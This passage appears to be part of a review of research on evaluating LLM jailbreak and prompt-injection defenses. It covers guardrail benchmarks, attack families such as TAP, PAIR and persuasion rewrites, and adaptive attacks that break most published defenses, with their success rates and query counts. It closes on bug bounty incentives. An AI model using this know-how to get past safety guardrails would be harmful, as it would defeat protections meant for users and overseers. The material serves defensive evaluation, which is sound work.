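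*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, a detector designed to recognize a new technique from a series of attack prompts. It measures how far a model's internal response to a prompt lies from its typical response to each known attack method, then converts this distance into a p-value. If 4 of 99 stored prompts from a method lie at least as far out as the new prompt, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05.

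For each known method, Persist-3 averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the method that best fits the recent prompts. The detector raises an alarm if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

In tests on sources that Qian and colleagues had held out, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of them, and another version that uses the whole prompt history detected 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing guardrail raised the share of successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is useful, but many new sources still went undetected, and Persist-3 reacts too late to stop an attacker who succeeds on the first or second prompt.

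### Ten guardrails on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Over half of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or corporate work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that developers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalize to new prompts, not by overall accuracy.

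The public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of over 30 points unrelated to learning or to the novelty of the prompts.

The table covers the nine guardrails for which Young gives both scores. The last column gives the loss on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals. It is a range because Young does not report how each guardrail did on the ten harmless new prompts. A negative number means the guardrail did better on the new prompts.

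| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts (%) | Accuracy on new prompts (%) | Loss (points) | Loss on harmful prompts alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
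| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The difference in the share of harmless prompts between the public and new sets explains essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's loss and most of ShieldGemma-9B's. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. But the three guardrails with the best public scores lost at least 31 points on harmful prompts, so the share of harmless prompts can't fully explain their drop.

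The corrected figures also show that a small loss is a poor reason to choose a guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones. IBM's larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught over 80% of the public harmful prompts and nearly as many of the new ones as the 5B model did, while wrongly flagging only 12% of the harmless prompts. The 8B model would be the better choice for almost any purpose, despite its much larger loss.

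The remaining drop could mean that the guardrails had learned the public prompts too closely, or that the new prompts were harder. The new prompts probably were harder, because Young avoided openly harmful wording in them. Difficulty also varied widely within the public data. Averaged over all the guardrails, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a set of mostly direct requests, and was 57% for jailbreaks collected from the internet.

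Some of the new prompts may not be attacks. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a customer's request for a late refund because of a death in the family. In Young's results, most prompts like these count as ones a guardrail should refuse. The labelers agreed closely with one another, but the guardrails' developers had their own definitions of harm, so a guardrail can correctly follow its developer's definition and still lose points.

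Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts, which could account for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's loss but not Qwen3Guard's. The small number of techniques is a bigger limitation than the small sample. Research and corporate framings make up 75 of the 145 prompts, so a guardrail that is weak on those two will do badly overall.

The best evidence of overfitting in this audit is that the guardrails' ranking changed. Qwen3Guard led on the public prompts, but it caught 29% to 36% of the harmful new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught 43% to 50%. If the new prompts had only been harder, we would expect Qwen3Guard to stay ahead. Part of its lead therefore seems to have been specific to the public prompts, although the two guardrails may also define harm differently.

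The public scores were still informative. Seven of the nine guardrails allowed at least 88% of harmless prompts. Among those seven, the three that caught the most public attacks also caught the most new ones, though in reverse order.

### Weak spots behind a low average

*Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge for each model. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the most robust on average, with a mean attack success rate of 9.13%. Fifteen of the attacks never succeeded against it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS-Attack 51.1% of the time.

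A smaller test could easily have missed both attacks. A random sample of five of the 30 attacks would have had a 69% chance of including neither. The mean over the other 28 was 5.0%.

Mousetrap also shows that publishing an attack does not guarantee a fix. Its paper appeared in February 2025, about six months before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B. RTS-Attack came out in October, so only that attack was newer than the model.

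Models were vulnerable to different attacks. The JAIL-CON-CIT attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and never against GPT-OSS-120B. The mean success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, and six attacks never succeeded. All 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time against the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. An average over attacks describes a uniformly weak model like this fairly well, but it is much less informative about newer models, which block some attacks completely and remain vulnerable to others.

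The 30 attacks are themselves a selected group. The researchers included only attacks that use text, need no access to a model's internals, and come from papers with results on one of two popular benchmarks.

### Differences between attack families and model versions

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks came from four families:

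- TAP lets a language model explore a branching tree of prompts, guided by the target's answers.
- PAIR rewrites a single prompt repeatedly after each refusal.
- PAP rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique, and gets no feedback.
- h4rm3l applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and familiar role-play templates.

An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

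| Attack family (ASR, %) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR (partial test) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not tested |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| h4rm3l | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

The fixed disguises hardly ever worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. They made up 70% of all attempts on Opus 4.8, so a single ASR over every attempt would have been 2.0%, less than a quarter of the rate for TAP. Franco avoids this by reporting the families separately and comparing all three models only on TAP and PAP.

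Encodings and role-play are among the most widely reported jailbreaks, so developers have had many chances to train against them. TAP and PAP are also published methods, from 2023 and 2024, but they use a language model to write new text for each request instead of reusing a fixed template. A reported technique therefore seems much harder to defend against when its wording keeps changing.

The newest model was the least robust to the two attack families tested on all three models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A company that relied on its old test results after switching to Fable 5.1 would have underestimated the success rate of persuasion and overestimated that of TAP on child-safety requests.

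Part of the difference comes from how often the models reply. Fable 5 answered 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, TAP's success rates were much closer together, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The gap on PAP remained, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The original rates are the right ones for estimating harm, because not answering also protects against misuse, but the rates among answered attempts help explain where the protection comes from.

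Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. He argues that a better attacker should raise the success rates of all attack families by similar amounts, which did not happen. The argument isn't certain, because persuasion is tried only once and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size, and says running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question.

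Other evidence suggests that newer models usually resist jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attack success rate generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within the same model family. The Fable result concerns one update from one company, so it is an exception to this trend and not strong evidence against it.

Measuring such a trend by replaying saved prompts can introduce another selection effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against the small model Llama-3.2-3B. All 786 succeeded again with the same settings, but up to 32% failed when the researchers changed only the date in the model's standing instructions to another plausible one.

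A new model can appear more robust when tested on old attacks, even if it isn't, because people save prompts that worked, including those that only just worked. Almost any change to the model or its settings will make some of these prompts fail, while prompts that would now succeed for the first time were never saved.

### Telling novelty from difficulty

A detector's score can drop on new data because the task has changed, but researchers sometimes attribute the drop to unfamiliar attacks. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's requests, and describes this as a complete failure to generalize to attacks published after the detector's release. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so a score of zero means that the detector caught nothing. But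 ProtectAI-v2 is a prompt-injection detector, and many of the JailbreakBench requests are plain harmful questions with no injected instruction.

Classifiers can be much less accurate on data from a new source, even when it is similar in kind to their training data. Fomin's classifiers lost between 1 and 25 points of accuracy on six datasets when he held the whole dataset out of training. A drop of that size on new prompts might only mean that a different person wrote or formatted them.

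Developers know what was in their training data, so they can check directly for one form of overfitting. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guardrail whose training data overlapped with one category of a public benchmark. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Removing the whole category lowered the share of attacks caught across the benchmark from 80.6% to 78.4%, so the known overlap had raised the score only slightly. This check can't rule out reworded copies elsewhere in the training data, and outsiders like Young usually can't do it.

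Outsiders could instead give the new prompts to a guardrail known to have trained on neither set. If it also does much worse on the new prompts than on the old ones, the new prompts are probably harder. Testers could also write the new prompts to match the old ones in topic and subtlety.

The most informative check may be to train the guardrail on some of the new prompts and test it on the rest. If it then catches the rest without many more false alarms, it had missed them mainly because they were unfamiliar. If it still misses them, either they are hard to tell from harmless prompts or the guardrail is too limited to learn the difference. Piet and colleagues effectively did this when they retrained their detector every week. In the final month, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%, so the later jailbreaks were no harder to detect once the detector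 had seen similar ones. Nobody appears to have tried this with Young's 145 prompts. That might be enough prompts, since the rapid-response guardrail learned so much from a single example of each technique.

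## Re-tests of published defenses by adaptive attackers

Most of the tests described so far used prewritten attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues instead ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Static and adaptive results for the same defenses

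The 12 defenses fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its task or away from harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- ProtectAI-v2, Prompt-Guard-2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guardrails.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

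Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. The table gives results for prompt injection on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, files and travel bookings. The static test used a single standard template. The adaptive attacker was an automated search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the median number of queries in the scenarios where the adaptive attacker succeeded.

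| Defense | Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Static ASR (%) | Adaptive ASR (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
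| ProtectAI-v2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | MetaSecAlign 70B | 73 | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 68 | 1 | 99 | 37 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72 | 0 | 75 | 58 |

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate for static attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could still redirect the model to a different task, which the model did about as accurately as with no defense.

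The static test was more misleading for some defenses than for others. Spotlighting's 1% comes from using it on top of MetaSecAlign, which had a static ASR of only 5% on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR by two points, or one or two scenarios out of 80. The static test alone could therefore have shown a developer that Spotlighting, Prompt-Guard-2 and Model Armor added little to that model. The test was far more misleading about MELON, PIGuard and undefended GPT-5 Mini, which all had a static ASR of zero.

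PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was still 71%. The agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Blocking so much may have helped PIGuard stop attacks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ProtectAI-v2 interfered with ordinary tasks just as much and had an ASR of 90%.

### Why defenses trained on fixed attacks failed

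Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks works badly because the existing sets are small, so a model can overfit to them, and because an attacker has no reason to stay close to the examples in them.

Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when trainers kept generating new attacks during training. This approach is harder to apply to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that almost any text might be an attack on a language model. A trainer therefore can't define the full set of attacks to search.

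Rando and colleagues also describe how a defense can score well without stopping attacks. If it filters answers with a model similar to the test's judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers. The test then counts those answers as failed attacks.

### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended models for $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

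This comparison favors the humans because it counts a success by anyone in a large group, whereas the search had one run per scenario and no restarts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. The contest is weak evidence that a skilled person beats a program, but it shows that the program missed attacks that people could find. A developer who relied on this search alone would have counted nine vulnerable scenarios as safe.

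Automated attackers also differ greatly in how often they succeed, so knowing that a test was adaptive reveals little about how hard it was. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted TAP and GCG to AgentDojo. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. TAP also did better with a more capable attacker model, unless that model's safety training made it refuse to write attacks.

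### Success rates over 15 rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from each additional attempt. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine job, such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the text it reads. Each of three models attacked all three, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker kept its memory of earlier rounds, but the defender started each round afresh. The table shows what the attack success rate (ASR) would have been if the contests had stopped after a given number of rounds.

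| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so the rates after 15 rounds are not an upper limit. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher final rates in the conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

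Part of the increase comes from the choice of scenarios. While developing the benchmark, Jain and colleagues revised scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. A scenario that attackers usually beat on the first attempt would have been less useful for the benchmark, so the increase could be smaller on tasks chosen differently.

A separate experiment on three of the scenarios suggests that feedback mattered more than the number of attempts. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with no memory of their earlier attempts won none.

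### Missing families or too little effort?

A static test can miss successful attacks because it lacks the attack families that would work, or because it includes only weak or outdated versions of them that a persistent attacker could improve. Only the first problem is a form of reporting bias. For the second, searching harder for stronger versions will help more than collecting more reports.

Much of the evidence suggests that adaptive attacks succeed more often because more effort goes into them. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough to break the defenses, and they noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacks. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, static attacks had a success rate of 23%. The automated search reached 76% with no information about the defense and 95% with full details of how it worked. Most of the increase therefore came from searching,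 and the last 19 points came from knowledge of the design.

More attempts also raise the success rate of attacks when the type of attacker stays the same. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

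An attack may also need new wording for each model. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests without changes. The messages worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. A list of attacks that beat one model can therefore make another look robust, even if the same techniques would work on it with some revision.

However, the static test in the 12-defense study used only one template, so it also left out nearly every published attack family. People had already reported those attacks, but the way the test was built or chosen excluded them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a broader static test, which took the most successful of several fixed attacks for each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate averaged 21.7% on this test and 41.8% with the most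 successful adaptive attacks. That 20-point gap is much smaller than most in the 12-defense study, and the gap on Llama-3.1-8B was only 11.5 points. The broader static test may be part of the reason, but the models, defenses and adaptive attackers also differed.

The lack of new strategies is also only weak evidence that few remain to be found. A language model that writes attacks learned from published text, so it tends to produce published techniques. It may miss the same attack families that the test omits, because nobody has reported them. Building an attacker to maximize success also does little to encourage variety. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker designed to find substantially different attacks, had a higher ASR when it only refined promising attacks than when it only explored new ones.

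Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, came closest to separating the effect of knowing techniques from the effect of effort. They had groups of cooperating AI agents attack Gemini 3.8 Flash on 100 simulated tasks. Some groups began with a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, some began with none, and some began with none but could save what worked for later tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) within 150 queries.

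| Attacker | No saved strategies (%) | Strategies from an older model (%) | Strategies saved during the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65 | 66 | 95 |

The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger attacker's, presumably because it could work out equally good ones itself. This suggests that a capable attacker doesn't depend on reported attacks. But strategies learned from the current target raised the stronger attacker's rate from 65% to 95%. Kurakin and colleagues' results do not show whether it gained new techniques from these strategies or only learned which familiar techniques this model was weak against.

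Attacker effort probably explains more of the gap in the 12-defense study than unreported techniques do. MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96% is therefore a poor estimate of reporting bias, though good evidence that the static score was unreliable. A more direct check would be to sort the successful attacks by family, especially the human attacks in the nine scenarios that the search failed to beat, and see which families were missing from published collections.

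### Do powerful attackers exaggerate the risk?

One objection is that few real attackers will make hundreds of attempts against one target. Under the adaptive ASR, a scenario counts as broken if any of up to 800 attempts succeeded, so PIGuard's 71% does not mean that 71% of everyday injections would get past it. Rando and colleagues mention the related view that several imperfect defenses together may make successful attacks sufficiently unlikely.

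Nasr and colleagues accept that guardrails are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security claims conventionally assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By this standard, a defense is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome it in a day. The researchers add that even when a strong test fails to break a defense, this doesn't prove the defense is robust.

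These positions are compatible because the objection concerns the average success rate in the simple model, while an adaptive test measures something closer to the worst-family rate. A company that expects only casual attacks could reasonably keep a guardrail that failed the adaptive test, as long as it doesn't call the guardrail secure.

The attacks also took less effort than one would expect from the objection. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. But the search used better feedback than many real attackers would get, including the guardrails' confidence scores. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page, for example, may never find out whether an agent read it.

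The contest gives some idea of how defenses affect individual attempts. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without a defense, compared with 0.4% with MELON. In a different scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with Prompt-Guard-2 (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A guardrail is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they played. Shorter attacks also scored more points, which encouraged people to keep reworking ones that already succeeded, so these rates are a poor guide to casual attacks.

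### Defenses that have withstood adaptive tests

The 12 defenses are not a representative sample. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defenses because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In these defenses, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text. That suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it can decide how to act on it. But because the study left these defenses out, it does not show that every kind of defense fails.

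Other defenses that work outside the model have also done well. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the average ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the agent was a small model, and they tested only one adaptive attack, which was written by hand and may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

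*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The exception used ordinary program code to check each answer before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result for protecting secrets, but a similar check for harmful advice would be much harder to write because such advice can take any form.

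Developers have also made the models themselves more resistant. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and several defenders against each other, so that the attacks kept changing as the defenders improved. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. This is much closer to the method that worked for image classifiers than training on a fixed list is. GPT-Red found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe some of its strategies as novel, which is a reason to doubt that published techniques cover everything. They report that GPT-5.6 is highly robust in their tests but say the problem is far from solved.

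Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models that Kurakin and colleagues attacked. They report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a large human contest succeed against recent Gemini models. In their main comparison, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded in attacking Argon within 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full 320. A developer who tested Argon only with the three weaker attackers would therefore have reported no successful attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models, and the injected instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to resist. The rates could therefore be lower for harmful instructions in the finished product.

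## What bug bounty records show about which flaws get reported

In a bug bounty, hunters (the people who look for flaws) choose their own targets, whereas researchers told the attackers in the adaptive tests what to attack. Hunters' choices depend partly on what a company pays for. Researchers have been able to study these choices in some detail because many companies have run bounties for ordinary software since Netscape's early one in 1995.

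### How a software bounty works

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and types of flaw it will pay for, and usually a table of rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Google's table from May 2024. Google paid up to $31,337 for a flaw that let someone run their own code on its main servers, but only $100 for a minor flaw in a low-priority product.

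After a hunter reports a flaw, reviewers triage the report by reproducing the flaw, checking that it is in scope and rating how serious it is. They usually pay only the first person to report a flaw and close later reports as duplicates. They may also decide that the product is working as intended or that the risk is too small to fix. Most reports to Google don't lead its engineers to record a bug.

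Many companies run their bug bounty programs through HackerOne, which gives hunters a reputation score. A hunter gains 7 points for a flaw that the company fixes, loses 5 for a report the company considers not applicable, and loses 10 for spam (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *From Reviewers' Lens*). Someone who isn't sure whether a flaw is in scope therefore risks losing points by reporting it.

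### What a hunter chooses to look for

Suppose a hunter spends *h* hours on a search and has a chance *q* of earning a reward *R*. The search pays *qR*/*h* per hour on average, where *q* is the chance that the hunter finds a flaw, reports it before anyone else and persuades the reviewers to accept it. A hunter who works for money will look for the class of flaw that pays the most per hour.

In a hypothetical example, a company pays $4,000 for account takeover flaws and $1,000 for prompt injections. A ten-hour search has a 10% chance of finding an account takeover flaw and a 40% chance of finding a prompt injection, so both pay $40 an hour on average. Hunters spend 1,000 hours on each. The company then removes prompt injection from its scope, and the hunters spend all their time on account takeovers.

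| | Takeover reports | Injection reports |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for both | 10 | 40 |
| Company pays only for takeovers | 20 | 0 |

The product hasn't changed, and the example assumes it has enough flaws of both kinds for the chances of finding one to stay the same. An attacker who spends ten hours looking for a prompt injection still has a 40% chance of finding one. But someone who saw only the reports might conclude that the company had solved prompt injection and that takeover flaws had become twice as common.

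Some real programs have similar exclusions. In May 2026, GitHub said that it generally doesn't count a prompt injection as a security bypass if the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool. GitHub reasons that the user decided to trust that content, and it still wants reports of attacks that don't depend on such a decision. Google's Chrome program, by contrast, has added rewards for problems in AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The rewards will probably increase reports of these problems even if the problems don't become more common.

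### How hunters say they choose programs

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24.

Scope was the most important factor in choosing a program, followed by the expected reward. In the model that Akgul and colleagues fitted to the ratings, a hunter would prefer scope to reward about 57% of the time and to the program's age about 87% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees liked a broad scope, mainly because it gave them more places to find flaws. One said that real attackers "don't have scopes, they just hit the target", and wanted to search the same way.

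The interviews mostly fit the simple formula. Three hunters looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. For them, *q* was too small for a large *R* to matter. But eight said other motives mattered more than money, and one reported flaws regardless of payment. A class of flaws with no reward may therefore still produce a few reports.

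Hunters may also leave a flaw unreported when the rules are unclear. Two told Akgul and colleagues that they might not report a potential flaw, to avoid an argument about scope.

Published reports influence what hunters look for next. Eighteen interviewees learned by reading them, and four said hunters could try the same flaw on other companies' products. A single report can therefore lead to many similar ones. The risk of duplicates partly offsets this, and two hunters said they avoided flaws that were popular with others.

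The researchers contacted hunters with recent public reports to recruit most of the people who rated the factors. They acknowledge that they probably missed people who had wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't. Those people might have explained better why some kinds of flaw go unreported.

### Google's 2024 reward increase

Wang and colleagues provide the best causal evidence of how much payment changes what hunters report, which surveys can't establish. They studied Google's main bounty program before and after it raised rewards in July 2024. Google increased the maximum for top-tier flaws, those in its most sensitive products, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

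Wang and colleagues counted distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities reported from January 2023 to December 2024. In the main program and its Cloud offshoot, 487 researchers reported 957 vulnerabilities. For comparison, they used two other Google programs, for abuse and open-source software, whose reward tables had not changed. In those programs, 199 researchers reported 367 vulnerabilities.

The table shows the average number of vulnerabilities per month. Elasticity is the percentage change in that number divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the payment is associated with about 20% more vulnerabilities. "High merit" is a label that Google's reviewers give to exceptionally good reports. The approximate figures come from the study's totals and shares.

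| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, main program | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| All, comparison programs | 14.88 | 16.50 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

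The largest relative increase in reports was in the tier where the maximum reward rose most. Reports also increased in the second and lowest tiers, and slightly in the comparison programs, but each of these increases could be due to chance.

Google received about 6 top-tier vulnerabilities in the 18 months before it raised its rewards and 20 in the six months after. Unless Google's most sensitive products happened to become much less secure at the same time, hunters could probably have found many similar flaws earlier. Anyone who relied on the earlier reports would have thought such flaws were much harder to find than they were.

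Wang and colleagues also separated veterans, who had reported to the program before rewards rose, from newcomers. Veterans found more top-tier and high-merit vulnerabilities than before but did not drive the overall increase, which suggests that they shifted their effort toward better-paid flaws. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small, unusually productive group of them accounted for much of the overall increase. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder for the higher rewards or come from other companies' programs. The data do not show which of these explanations apply.

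The study covers one company and only the six months after the change. Google also launched a separate Cloud program in October 2024, which may itself have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues excluded all Cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit vulnerabilities remained. The evidence that payment changes the mix of reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases their number.

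Google changed the categories in its reward table at the same time, so some of the top-tier increase might come from the new labels. The relabeling wouldn't explain the increase in high-merit reports.

The elasticities are also rough because the average payment is a poor measure of what Google was offering. The average depends on which flaws people report, and in the comparison programs it rose by 76% although their reward tables stayed the same.

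### Why a quiet program may still have flaws

Bug bounty programs usually receive fewer reports as they age. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Most received a burst of valid reports in their first weeks, followed by a long decline. Their fitted curve implies that a typical program received about 40% as many reports in week 50 as in week 5.

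This could mean that hunters had found most of the flaws, but Maillart and colleagues also found that hunters had a reason to leave. Within one program, the chance of a hunter making a *k*th find fell roughly as *k*^−1.85, while the hunter's total reward rose as *k*^1.40. The total reward at the tenth find was about 25 times the reward at the first, but the chance of reaching the tenth was 1.4% as high. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell to about a third of its starting value. For hunters who worked across programs, the same calculation gives an expected payoff about 55% above its starting value.

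Hunters appear to have shifted toward new programs. For each new program that opened in a given month, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports each. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how many hours hunters spent searching, so their calculation does not account for that time.

If a program's reports fall from 20 a month to 5, three-quarters of the flaws may be gone, or three-quarters of the hunters may have left. We can't tell which from the reports alone. The drop would be better evidence of safety if the company knew that people with relevant skills were still searching as hard as before.

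### Triage and the flood of AI-generated reports

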